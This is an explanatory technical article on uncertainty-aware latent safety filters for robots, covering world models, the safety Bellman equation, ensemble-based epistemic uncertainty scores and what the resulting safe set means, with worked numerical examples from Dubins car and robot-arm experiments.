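# Treating high-uncertainty latent states as failures in reach-avoid safety filters

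## What does a latent safety filter do, and why does it trust unfamiliar states?

A safety filter is control software that checks a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. The actions come from a policy, a rule that picks an action for the current situation. A neural network or a person with a hand controller can serve as the policy. For each action, the filter predicts where it would lead. If the robot could still avoid failure from there, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from a fallback policy, whose only purpose is to avoid failure.

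Many such filters rest on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for computing the states from which a system can stay out of a forbidden region forever, and the actions that keep it out. The classical method needs equations for how the world responds to the robot, a formula for the forbidden region, and a grid over all the state variables. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, far too many for such a grid.

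Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, avoided these requirements by learning from recordings. Their main example is a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. There are no usable equations for how loose sweets move in a soft bag, but a person can easily see in a photograph whether any have spilled. They recorded 1,300 trajectories (1,000 of random motion, 150 of clean grasps and 150 of spills), labelled the visible failures by hand, trained a world model on the recordings and ran the reachability analysis inside that model. The result is a latent safety filter called LatentSafe. However, a learned model can be badly wrong about situations the recordings never covered. To address this, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution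 Failures*, proposed UNISafe, which also counts such situations as failures.

### The world model and its failure set

A world model learns to compress observations into short vectors, called latent states, and to predict how actions change them. Its two main parts are an encoder and latent dynamics. The encoder takes the current observation (camera images and the robot's own sensor readings) and the model's earlier prediction for this moment, and produces the latent state z. In one of the experiments below, z contains 544 numbers. The latent dynamics take z and an action a and predict the next latent state z′, often by sampling from a predicted distribution.

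Because z′ has the same form as z, the software can feed it back in with another action, and then do the same with each new prediction. Researchers call this chain an imagined rollout. It avoids wear on the robot and spilled sweets, but no observation corrects it once it has started, so errors can build up. In a simulated maze in *MEND* (2026), the imagined agent and the real one match at first, but by step 17 the imagined one has drifted to a part of the maze that the real one never visits.

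To reason about safety the filter needs a third part, a failure classifier. This is the margin function ℓ, which turns a latent state into a single score. Nakamura and colleagues trained it with a simple penalty. For some small constant c > 0, each safe observation adds max(0, c − ℓ(z)) to the training loss and each failure adds max(0, c + ℓ(z)). The penalty disappears once safe observations score at least c and failures score −c or lower; without the constant, a classifier that returned zero everywhere would have no loss at all. The failure set is then the region where the score is negative:

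F = { z : ℓ(z) < 0 }

From here on, a positive value means safe. Hsu and colleagues, among others, use the opposite sign, so readers will need to check the convention when they consult the literature.

Everything after the encoder works on z alone, which limits what the filter can do. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, the filter must classify both the same way. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, add that a proof of safety in the latent space does not automatically carry over to the physical system. Nakamura and colleagues similarly concede that, with their own method, even a perfect solution would assure only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

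### The safety Bellman equation

The failure set contains only states where a failure has already happened, so a filter that checked only for those states would act too late. In one simulated test, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones and fails if a red block falls over. Nakamura and colleagues examined a recorded 28-step sequence that ends in a fall. The blocks began to tip at step 14, and from then on the fall was unavoidable, but the margin function turned negative only at the last step, when the blocks were already down.

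What the filter needs is the worst margin still to come, given the best possible driving. That is the safety value function V:

V(z) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(z_t) ), starting from z_0 = z

V(z) is the highest value at which any policy, followed indefinitely from z, can keep its lowest margin. If V(z) is zero or more, some policy keeps the robot out of the failure set, and z belongs to the safe set. Otherwise, every policy ends in failure. In the block example, V was already negative at step 14.

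Nobody can try every policy, but the definition has a recursive structure. The lowest margin along a trajectory is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the lowest margin from the next step onwards. The robot can no longer change the first. It can influence the second through its next action, and the best it can do is to move to the next state with the highest V. Hence

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

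where z′ is the latent state that the dynamics predict from z and a. If the dynamics are random, Nakamura and colleagues average V(z′) over the possible outcomes. Control theorists call an equation that ties a state's value to that of its successor a Bellman equation, and this one is the safety Bellman equation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, also has a Bellman equation, but it uses a sum over time instead of the minimum. A sum is unsuitable for safety because high margins at some steps can offset a collision at another. Suppose one route has margins of 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, where the −1 is a collision, and another has a margin of 0.2 at all five steps. The sums are 3 and 1, so a learner that adds up margins ranks the route with the collision higher. The minima are −1 and 0.2, which rank the safe route higher. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi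 safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes additive payoffs as "unsuitable for reasoning about safety" and sets out to adapt the learning algorithms to the minimum.

The obstacle they had to remove is a technical one. Value-learning methods start from a guess for V and apply the Bellman equation to it again and again. The standard proof that this converges requires a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two guesses closer together. The safety Bellman equation does not have this property. A parked robot shows what goes wrong. Its next state is its present state, so the equation reads V = min{ℓ, V}, and every number at or below ℓ solves it. The fix is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

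V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode stops immediately and only the present margin counts. For the parked robot, the equation now has only one solution, V = ℓ, which is correct.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that the early discounted forms only approximate the original reachability problem. Suppose a robot's margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, where it drops to −1 and stays there. The true value is −1 from the start, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which is negative only while γᵏ exceeds one half. The discounted value is therefore negative at most 6 steps before the failure at γ = 0.9, and at most 68 steps before it at γ = 0.99. This error makes states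 look safer than they are. It shrinks as γ approaches 1, so practitioners raise γ during training. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 in a baseline they ran on humanoid robots.

LatentSafe approximates V with a neural network trained entirely in imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from the encoding of a real recorded observation. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stopped the rollouts after 25 steps to keep them from drifting too far from the data.

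### The switching rule

At run time the filter takes the current latent state z and the proposed action, predicts the next latent state z′, and compares V(z′) with a small number δ, the filter margin:

- if V(z′) > δ, the robot carries out the proposed action;
- if V(z′) ≤ δ, the robot carries out the fallback policy's action, the one that leads to the highest V.

In theory, δ = 0 is enough, but Nakamura and colleagues note that practitioners choose a positive value to allow for numerical error and delay. Their experiments used 0.4 in the simulated block task and 0.3 on the real arm.

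The rule doesn't depend on where the proposed action came from, so one filter can guard any policy. On the real arm, the same filter stopped a person from yanking the bag up by its closed end and let the person lift it freely by the open end. In the simulated block task, across 50 runs, a red block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and in 20% with it. Successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%, so the filter reduced failures without leaving more tasks unfinished.

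LatentSafe and UNISafe are avoid-only filters, designed to keep the robot out of the failure set, so a robot that stands still forever can satisfy them. A reach-avoid filter adds a target set and accepts a state only if the robot can reach the target from there without entering the failure set.

### The Dubins car and the missing region

Researchers in this field first test most of their ideas on a simulated Dubins car, which is simple enough for a grid-based solver to compute the exact safe set for comparison. The car's true state is its position and heading. It drives at a fixed 1 m/s, and every 0.05 seconds the controller chooses to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second or go straight. In the LatentSafe version, the car must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The filter receives a 128-by-128 image, the heading, and a world model trained on 2,000 trajectories of random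 steering, but not the car's position or equations of motion.

The example also shows how ℓ and V differ. At these settings, the car's tightest turn is a circle of radius 0.8 m. A car heading straight for the middle of the obstacle must start turning at least 0.52 m before the edge to clear it, about ten steps before contact. Between that point and the edge, the margin ℓ is still positive but V is already negative.

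With good data, the method works well in this experiment. The learned V had the same sign as the exact solution for 97.6% of states, and the filter misclassified only 0.3% of states as safe when they were unsafe. From 250 starting points where a perfect controller can avoid the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback policy avoided it 240 times. A filter with access to the car's true state avoided it 246 times, so working from images reduced performance only slightly.

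Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive, depending on what is missing. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the world model on recordings without any right turns. The filter then classed as unsafe every state from which only a right turn could save the car. This error is a nuisance, but it is on the side of caution because the missing data removed an escape route.

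Seo and colleagues instead removed knowledge of a hazard. Their car has two forbidden regions, one round and one rectangular, and the training data contain no trajectory that enters the rectangle. They then had the world model predict the outcome of a sequence of actions that steers the car into it. As soon as the car crosses the edge of the rectangle in this prediction, it "teleports" to a safe spot in the next predicted image. Machine-learning researchers call a confident prediction with no basis in the data a hallucination. Every state along the predicted route has a positive margin, both before and after the jump, so the minimum over time is also positive and the filter classifies the route into the rectangle as safe.

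*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin to explain the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so someone who knows for certain that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin only a few times does not yet know whether it is fair. Uncertainty about the inside of the rectangle is epistemic, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only with data from a new source. A thousand more safe drives around the rectangle would provide no information about its inside. Getting that information requires driving in, which on a real robot means causing the failure in question.

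### Why maximising over actions finds the errors

The safety Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated. Such errors might be rare enough to ignore if the filter evaluated actions at random.

Suppose the car has come too close to the known round obstacle, and each of its three actions has a true value of −0.5. The world model is nearly right about two of them, giving −0.5 and −0.6. The third leads to a state the data hardly cover, and the model wrongly predicts that the car will be on open ground, with a value of +0.4. The maximum is then +0.4, so the filter treats an unsafe state as safe. If the model had instead erred downward and given −1.4, the maximum would have been −0.5, the correct value. Taking the maximum therefore discards most downward errors but keeps upward ones. The more actions there are to compare, the more likely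 it is that at least one has a large upward error.

The false +0.4 then spreads to the states one step earlier through their own maximum, and to the states before them in the same way. The minimum in the equation doesn't prevent this, because it can only preserve a failure that the model predicts, and the model predicts none along the hallucinated route. The fallback policy also steers toward the imaginary escape, because it picks the action with the highest V. This explains why Seo and colleagues warn that hallucinations can make a filter ineffective even against failures that the training data contain.

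This effect has been known since policies were first trained inside learned models. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a model of a video game, where the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In some early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, the trained agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the actual game, where random play scored 210. Ha and Schmidhuber argued that such a policy usually goes to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

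Better models do not remove the problem in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The proof concerns summed rewards, so it does not strictly cover objectives that take a minimum over time. But the car example depends only on taking the maximum over actions, which both settings do.

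The problem is also hard to detect during training. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent for a team battle game trained in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps and gradually learned to stop fighting, which lost it real matches. No quantity measured inside the model, including reward, had a correlation above 0.37 with real wins, while kills and deaths in real matches had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. A safety value function trained entirely in imagination has the same problem. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe the result as overconfidence that delays the filter's intervention when the robot needs it most.

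Rejecting predicted latent states that do not resemble the training data would miss errors like the teleporting car. After the jump, the car is on open ground, which is common in the training data, and the margin function correctly scores that state as safe. Seo and colleagues observe that world models tend to produce familiar-looking outputs from unfamiliar inputs. The error is in the transition between states, so UNISafe measures epistemic uncertainty for each pair of latent state and action and includes the result in the margin function.

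## How is a high-uncertainty transition turned into a failure?

UNISafe adds a score u to the latent safety filter that is high when the training data give little support for a predicted transition. If u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter counts the transition as a failure, just like a toppled block, and the safety Bellman equation propagates the effect to the values of earlier states. Seo and colleagues first train the world model and freeze it, then train several small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much their predictions disagree. They include this disagreement in the margin function and train the value function in imagination as before.

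### An ensemble beside a frozen world model

The small networks form an ensemble of K predictors with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each takes a latent state z and an action a and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state, with a mean μ and a variance for every coordinate. The Dubins car experiments use ten predictors and the robot-arm experiments use five.

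The predictors train on the same recordings as the world model. The frozen encoder turns each recording into a sequence of latent states, so a predictor sees triples (z, a, z′) that really occurred. For each triple it tries to minimise

(μ − z′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ − z′) + log det C

where C is the diagonal matrix of predicted variances. A large predicted variance makes errors cheaper, but the log-determinant charges for it, so a predictor does best by giving large variances only where the outcomes really scatter. The variance therefore comes to stand for aleatoric uncertainty.

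UNISafe measures epistemic uncertainty by how much its predictors disagree. They tend to agree where the recordings are dense, because they learned from the same data, but where there are no recordings, each predictor's output depends mostly on its starting weights. The idea comes from work on exploration. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) describes an agent that seeks out the transitions on which its models disagree, because it would learn most from them. UNISafe computes the same kind of score but forbids the transitions where it is high. Its predictors share one dataset and differ only in their starting weights, whereas Shyam and colleagues also gave each model a different subset of the data.

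The ensemble has no say in where an imagined rollout goes. The world model still supplies z′, and the predictors supply only u.

Seo and colleagues use a separate ensemble instead of training several world models and comparing them, for several reasons. A world model learns its latent space and its dynamics together, so the next latent state that each copy should predict would keep changing during training. World models of this type also learn their dynamics by matching distributions, which doesn't fit the usual way of training an ensemble. Other researchers have worked around this by training several dynamics models inside one world model and picking one at random at each step, but in the UNISafe experiments this gave weaker representations and less reliable uncertainty estimates. The world model's own predicted variance was not well calibrated either. World models are also large and getting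 larger, while the separate ensemble needs 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory, and a desktop computer can produce both the next latent state and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds.

The price is that u measures disagreement among the small networks, and the world model may be wrong where they happen to agree.

### Measuring the disagreement

The variance of the K predicted means is the obvious score, but it fails when the system is noisy. Suppose two predictors forecast a single coordinate and their means are 2 apart. Their forecasts clearly differ if each predicts a variance of 1, but are nearly the same if each predicts a variance of 100. The variance of the means is the same in both cases, so a filter that used it would tend to forbid situations that are noisy but familiar. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023)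 raises the same problem for robots that explore, where a bonus for total uncertainty may reward sensor noise as well as missing knowledge.

UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence instead. It rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Mix the K predicted distributions in equal parts and take the entropy of the mixture, which reflects total uncertainty. Then subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty:

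u = H(mixture of the K predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

With the usual Shannon entropy there is no exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians, and estimating it by sampling would be slow in a large latent space. Rényi's family of entropies contains one that avoids the difficulty, the quadratic entropy H(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx. Squaring a mixture gives products of pairs of Gaussians, and the integral of each product has an exact formula. Up to a constant that cancels, the integral for predictors i and j is

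Gᵢⱼ = det(Cᵢ + Cⱼ)^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Cᵢ + Cⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) )

and the score becomes

u = −log( (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ) + (1/K) Σᵢ log Gᵢᵢ

where Σ denotes a sum. G is large when two predictions overlap and close to zero when they are far apart.

For two one-dimensional predictors with the same variance s² and means a distance m apart, this simplifies to

u = log 2 − log( 1 + exp(−m²/4s²) )

With m = 2 and a variance of 1, the exponential is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and u ≈ 0.38. With a variance of 100, the exponential is about 0.99 and u ≈ 0.005. The same gap between the means gives a u about 76 times smaller.

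The score u cannot exceed log K. Every Gᵢⱼ is positive, so leaving out the terms with i ≠ j can only raise the score. This leaves log K, minus the logarithm of the average Gᵢᵢ, plus the average of log Gᵢᵢ. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the total is at most log K, which is 0.69 for two predictors, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. In the two-predictor example, a gap of 6 between the means brings u within 0.0002 of log K, so u is almost the same for a gap of 6 as for a gap of 60. This matters little for a rule that only compares u with a threshold, provided the threshold is below log K. If the threshold were above log K, no transition could count as a failure.

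*Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) points out that the quadratic entropy gives most weight to likely outcomes and tends to ignore unlikely ones. As a result, a rare outcome that appears in only one predictor's output barely changes u.

More seriously, differences in predicted variance can push the score down. Two identical predictions score 0, but two one-dimensional predictions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 10,000 score about −0.95, as if they agreed more closely than identical predictions. In many dimensions, much smaller differences are enough. If two predictors have 544 coordinates, the size of the latent state in the Dubins car experiments, and one predicts variances 5% larger than the other's throughout, the score is about −5.25 however far apart the means are. Shyam and colleagues worried instead that an agent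 in a nearly noiseless world would waste effort on matching tiny variances. Their remedy, moving every predicted variance nine-tenths of the way to a fixed upper bound, also shrinks differences between variances. Seo and colleagues describe no comparable step. Their score performed well in experiments, so the variances of real predictors probably don't differ as consistently as in this example, but this is worth checking on transitions far from the data.

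UNISafe has no separate penalty for noise because u deliberately excludes aleatoric uncertainty. The value function averages over possible next states, as in LatentSafe, so a familiar action that occasionally fails at random may still look safe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this case by training the filter against the worst plausible outcome.

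### The augmented state and margin

With a score for each transition, UNISafe can extend the latent state. The augmented state is the pair (z, u), where u is the uncertainty of the transition that led to z. If the robot takes action a, the world model predicts z′ and the ensemble gives the new uncertainty u′ = D(z, a), where D is the divergence just defined. The new margin is

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

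ε is the uncertainty threshold, which conformal calibration sets from held-out recordings, and κ is the positive penalty scale. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. States with a negative margin make up the augmented failure set, the union of known failures and uncertainty failures.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, and the Dubins car is on open ground, where ℓ(z) = 1. If it got there by ordinary driving with u = 0.2, the margin is min{1, 0.3} = 0.3. If it got there by the hallucinated jump out of the rectangle with u = 1.1, the margin is min{1, −0.6} = −0.6. Only the jump is a failure, even though the latent state z is the same in both cases.

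Seo and colleagues measured how much accuracy a detector loses when it uses only the latent state z and not the action. They used a method that estimates how common an input is in the training data. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 0.92 with pairs of latent state and action and 0.77 with latent states alone.

The safety Bellman equation keeps its form:

V(z, u) = min{ ℓ̃(z, u), maxₐ V(z′, u′) }

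In the car example, the value at the end of the jump can no longer be higher than −0.6, however safe the predicted future looks from there. The equation then passes this value back to the state before the jump and takes the maximum over all the actions available there. If the car can still turn away from the rectangle, turning gives the highest value and the state remains safe. If every action leads to a known or uncertain failure, the state becomes unsafe, and the same calculation is repeated for the states that lead to it.

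This backward step distinguishes UNISafe from a simple check on uncertainty. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same closed-form divergence, also with a calibrated threshold, to discard candidate controller settings on which the ensemble disagrees too much. This check can reject individual settings, but by itself it does not warn that the robot is about to run out of acceptable options. UNISafe's value function is meant to provide that warning and a policy for acting on it.

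The change also corrects the error in the earlier example, where the car was already too close to the round obstacle. The car's actions had values of −0.5, −0.6 and an overestimated +0.4. If the transition behind the +0.4 has an uncertainty margin of −1, that action's value drops to −1, the maximum becomes −0.5, and the filter correctly classifies the state as unsafe.

The size of the penalty also matters here. If the uncertainty margin were −0.3, the maximum would be −0.3. The state would still count as unsafe, but the fallback policy would choose the unfamiliar action, because −0.3 is the highest of the three values. So when no safe action is left, κ helps determine whether the robot takes an unfamiliar action or one it predicts will fail, and a small κ favours the unfamiliar action. Seo and colleagues give no value for κ, so it is unclear how their fallback policy would behave in this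 situation.

### Why κ and γ affect how early the filter reacts

The size of the penalty κ affects how many steps ahead the filter detects danger, because the equation used in training contains the discount factor γ. If the value function solved the undiscounted equation exactly, every positive κ would give the same safe set, since any positive κ makes the margin negative when u > ε and the minimum preserves the sign.

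The earlier example of a robot with a margin of 1 that is heading for an unavoidable failure extends to any size of penalty. If the robot is heading for an uncertainty failure with a margin of −κ, the discounted value k steps before it is

Vₖ = 1 − (1 + κ)γᵏ

because each step back multiplies the gap between V and 1 by γ. The largest k for which this is negative is the number of steps ahead at which the sign of V still reveals the danger:

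| Discount factor γ | κ = 1 | κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 229 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 23,024 steps |

Four steps would be too few even for the Dubins car, which has to begin turning about ten steps before it would hit the round obstacle. Increasing κ extends the lookahead only logarithmically, so raising γ is far more effective. At γ = 0.85, looking 100 steps ahead would require a penalty of more than ten million, and the value network would have to fit a jump of that size between neighbouring states.

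However, learning is slow when γ is close to 1. Each application of the discounted equation is only guaranteed to reduce the error in V to γ times its previous value, so halving the error can take up to 5 applications at γ = 0.85 and up to 6,932 at γ = 0.9999. For the robot-arm tasks, Seo and colleagues start with γ = 0.85 and raise it to 0.9999 during training, so that the value function first reflects immediate danger and then danger further ahead. For the car, which has only three actions to compare, they use 0.9999 throughout.

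Chen and colleagues call this tension a basic weakness of the discounted equation, since one number controls both training stability and accuracy. Their alternative, developed for judging a fixed policy, takes the worst margin over a randomly chosen number of steps and only sometimes adds the network's estimate of what comes after. One parameter controls how far ahead the method looks, and another keeps training stable. UNISafe uses the standard equation, so its filter has the optimistic error shown in the table. Hsu and colleagues note that the discounted value of an avoid-only problem, unlike that of their reach-avoid version, is not guaranteed to err on the side of caution.

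When outcomes are random, κ in practice also sets how much risk of entering unfamiliar territory is acceptable. If the robot ends up in an uncertainty failure with probability p and otherwise stays at a margin of +1, the average value, ignoring the discount, is 1 − (1 + κ)p. This is negative only if p exceeds 1/(1 + κ), so the filter tolerates a failure probability of up to one half when κ = 1 and up to one tenth when κ = 9.

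### How the implementation departs from the formula

The filter that Seo and colleagues describe in their appendix differs from the equations above in several ways. Most importantly, the learned value function does not take u as an input. For the robot-arm tasks, this function is a network Q(z, a), which estimates the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. Uncertainty affects it only through the margins in its training targets.

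Leaving u out need not lose any information. The uncertainty of a transition depends only on z and a, so Q(z, a) can in principle learn to be negative for unfamiliar actions. But the training code has to assign the penalty to the action that causes it. Suppose it instead assigned the penalty to the state in which the action ends, and that one in ten visits to some patch of open ground came from a hallucinated jump. The network receives the same input for both kinds of visit, so if ordinary visits have a target of +1 and jumps a target of −1, training by squared error settles on the average, 0.8. The patch then looks safe, and no negative value passes back to the state before the jump. The appendix defines the stored margin as that of the augmented state but doesn't specify which action it goes with, so anyone reimplementing UNISafe should take care on this point.

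The formula and the appendix also differ on the penalty. Under the formula, a transition just above the threshold gets a margin just below zero, while the appendix describes a fixed margin of −κ for every transition above the threshold. The fixed margin can keep the discounted value V negative for more steps before a failure. Suppose κ = 1, γ = 0.85 and a transition exceeds the threshold by 0.1. Under the formula, its margin is −0.1, and V is already positive one step earlier, at 1 − 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.065. With the fixed margin, V is still negative four steps before the same failure.

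At run time the filter makes two separate checks on the proposed action. It switches to the fallback policy if

- D(z, a) > ε, meaning that the ensemble disagrees too much about the action itself, or
- Q(z′, a′) ≤ δ, meaning that the next state has too low a safety value even if the fallback policy takes over there and chooses a′.

The separate uncertainty check is necessary because the value of the next state is computed from z′ alone. That value could be high after a hallucinated jump to open ground, and only the check on D(z, a) would catch the jump. Seo and colleagues state that the two checks together are equivalent to the single condition V(z′, u′) ≤ δ. This is true with the fixed penalty but only approximately true with the original formula, because the margin κ(ε − u) falls to δ slightly before u reaches the threshold ε. With κ = 1 and the δ = 0.1 of their simulated block task, the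 formula would reject transitions with u between ε − 0.1 and ε, which the two checks allow if the next state is safe enough.

During training in the Dubins car experiments, Seo and colleagues also drop the uncertainty penalty when the car leaves the area that the recordings cover, more than 1 m from the centre along either axis. Nothing dangerous is there, but the world model has little training data from there, and disagreement alone does not distinguish dangerous unfamiliar places from safe ones. Without the exception, UNISafe would treat a car that avoided the obstacle and then left the area as having failed. The exception is reasonable for testing the method near the obstacle, but it relies on the car's true position, which a robot working from camera images would not have.

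### When the robot stops

The fallback policy learned from the same recordings and inside the same world model, so in a sufficiently strange situation its action may be as unreliable as the one it replaces. UNISafe therefore applies the uncertainty check to the fallback action too. If the filter rejects the proposed action and D(z, a) also exceeds ε for the fallback action, the robot halts and waits for a person.

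Seo and colleagues demonstrated this on a remotely controlled robot arm that removes blocks from a Jenga tower. The filter intervened when the operator tried to push a block sideways. When the target block was a colour absent from the training data, the predictions of what would happen next still agreed closely enough to keep the fallback action's uncertainty below the threshold, and the robot carried on. When the images differed much more from the training data, the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the robot stopped.

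The rule covers only some of the ways the fallback policy can fail. It checks the uncertainty of the next action but not its safety value, so if the robot is heading for a known failure that it can no longer avoid, the fallback policy keeps choosing the best available action. Halting also has to be safe. It usually is for an arm beside a Jenga tower, unless a block is already half out and the tower is leaning, but the simulated Dubins car has no way to stop.

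## What does the resulting safe set mean?

UNISafe's safe set consists of the states whose safety value is zero or more. The calculation uses only the world model, the ensemble and the failure classifier, so the set may not match the states that are safe for the real robot. The set is easiest to understand in a simplified case where the dynamics are deterministic and the value function solves the safety Bellman equation exactly, without a discount.

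### The largest set the robot can stay in

Let f(z, a) be the latent state that the world model predicts after action a in state z, and let D(z, a) again be the uncertainty of that transition. The safe set K is then the largest set of latent states in which every state z meets two conditions:

- ℓ(z) ≥ 0, so z is not a known failure;
- some action a has D(z, a) ≤ ε and leads to a state f(z, a) that is also in K.

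Seo and colleagues do not define the set this way, but the definition follows from their equations. If a state has a value of zero or more, the minimum in the Bellman equation ensures that its own margin is not negative and that its best action leads to another state with a value of zero or more. The margin of that next state includes the uncertainty of the step, which is therefore at most ε. So the states with non-negative values meet both conditions. Conversely, in any set that meets both conditions, the robot can keep taking the action that the second one provides. It never encounters a negative margin, so its value is not negative either. A largest set exists because merging two sets that meet the conditions gives another one that does. (The full state is the pair (z, u). It is safe if z is in K and the transition that led to z had an uncertainty of at most ε.)

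Mathematicians call such a set a viability kernel, and control theorists call it the maximal control-invariant safe set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) describes the undiscounted value function in these terms for filters that count only known failures.

For a small problem, one can find K by starting with every state that the classifier accepts and repeatedly deleting states that have no familiar action leading to a remaining state, until nothing changes. For example, suppose a car moves forward one cell per step along a corridor. Cell 5 is a wall, which the classifier marks as a failure. The only way out is a turning at cell 3, which leads to a roundabout where the car can circle forever. Cell 4 is deleted first, because its only action leads to the wall. If the recordings cover the turning, the deletions stop there and cells 1 to 3 are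 safe. If no recorded car took the turning, its uncertainty exceeds ε, so cells 3, 2 and 1 are also deleted, in that order, leaving no safe cell in the corridor. Raising ε can only add states to K, because it makes more actions available.

A smaller set that meets the two conditions also keeps the modelled robot out of failure. The undiscounted equation has many solutions, as the parked robot showed, but by the argument above, the non-negative states of every exact solution meet the two conditions and so lie in K. Picking the wrong solution can therefore make a safe state look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe state look safe. The discounted equation that UNISafe trains with lacks this guarantee because its error is optimistic.

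### Unfamiliar but harmless states

K reflects the model and its recordings, so two identical robots in front of the same Jenga tower can have different safe sets if they learned from different data. If the model is perfect and all failures are known, a system with V < 0 is, as Cao and Bansal put it, "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". But in UNISafe, a negative value may mean only that the recordings don't cover any way to avoid failure. The car in cell 1 of the corridor, for example, has a negative value even though it could take the turning without harm.

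The value is not a probability either. If a designer doubled every margin, all the values would double and K would stay the same, so a value of 0.4 does not indicate how often the robot will fail. Conformal calibration uses a probability, but only to limit how often familiar transitions exceed the threshold. Seo and colleagues therefore call it a component-level assurance and state that the filter as a whole does not guarantee zero failures.

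In the Dubins car experiments, states outside the map (the area that the recordings cover) are unfamiliar but harmless, and they were exempted from the uncertainty penalty. If they had counted as failures, a car heading straight for an edge less than 0.8 m away would have been classed as unsafe, because even its tightest turn carries it another 0.8 m towards the edge. The gap between the obstacle and the nearest edge is only 0.5 m, so this would have applied to every car in that gap heading straight for the edge.

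If everything outside the map counted as a failure, a car that had just passed the obstacle and was driving straight towards the nearest edge would be classified as unsafe, even though it was moving away from the only real hazard. K would not be empty, since a car can circle the obstacle forever at a radius of 0.8 m, but it would exclude many of the states in which the car has avoided the obstacle.

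### Avoiding both dangers at once

Two separate filters, one for known failures and one for unfamiliar transitions, may not give the same protection, even if the system allows an action only when both accept it, because K may be smaller than the overlap of their safe sets.

Suppose a car reaches a fork. The left road ends in a ditch that appears in many recordings. No recorded car has taken the right road, and the world model predicts open ground there. Let ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, and suppose that the margins on each road stay the same from then on:

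| Road | Known-failure margin | Uncertainty | Uncertainty margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Right | 1 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If the car arrived at the fork by ordinary driving, both of its margins there are positive. A filter for known failures alone would classify the fork as safe because the car can go right, and a filter for uncertainty alone would do the same because the car can go left. UNISafe gives each road the smaller of its two margins. No single action avoids both dangers, so even the better road has a value of −0.6 and the fork is unsafe.

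With two separate filters, the car could drive up to the fork, where the two fallback policies would steer it toward opposite roads. Adding an uncertainty check to LatentSafe at run time would cause the same problem. UNISafe instead marks the fork itself as unsafe, so it can intervene earlier, when the car may still have another route.

This holds for any numbers. If we take the smaller of the two margins for each action, the largest of these values can't exceed either margin's own maximum over the actions. K therefore always lies inside the overlap, and equals it only if no state forces a choice like this one.

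### What a real robot needs

For K to keep a real robot safe, five conditions must hold:

- where the ensemble's uncertainty is low, the world model's error is small;
- the classifier recognises failures among familiar states;
- the encoder keeps everything that safety depends on;
- the learned value function is close to the exact solution;
- the robot starts inside K.

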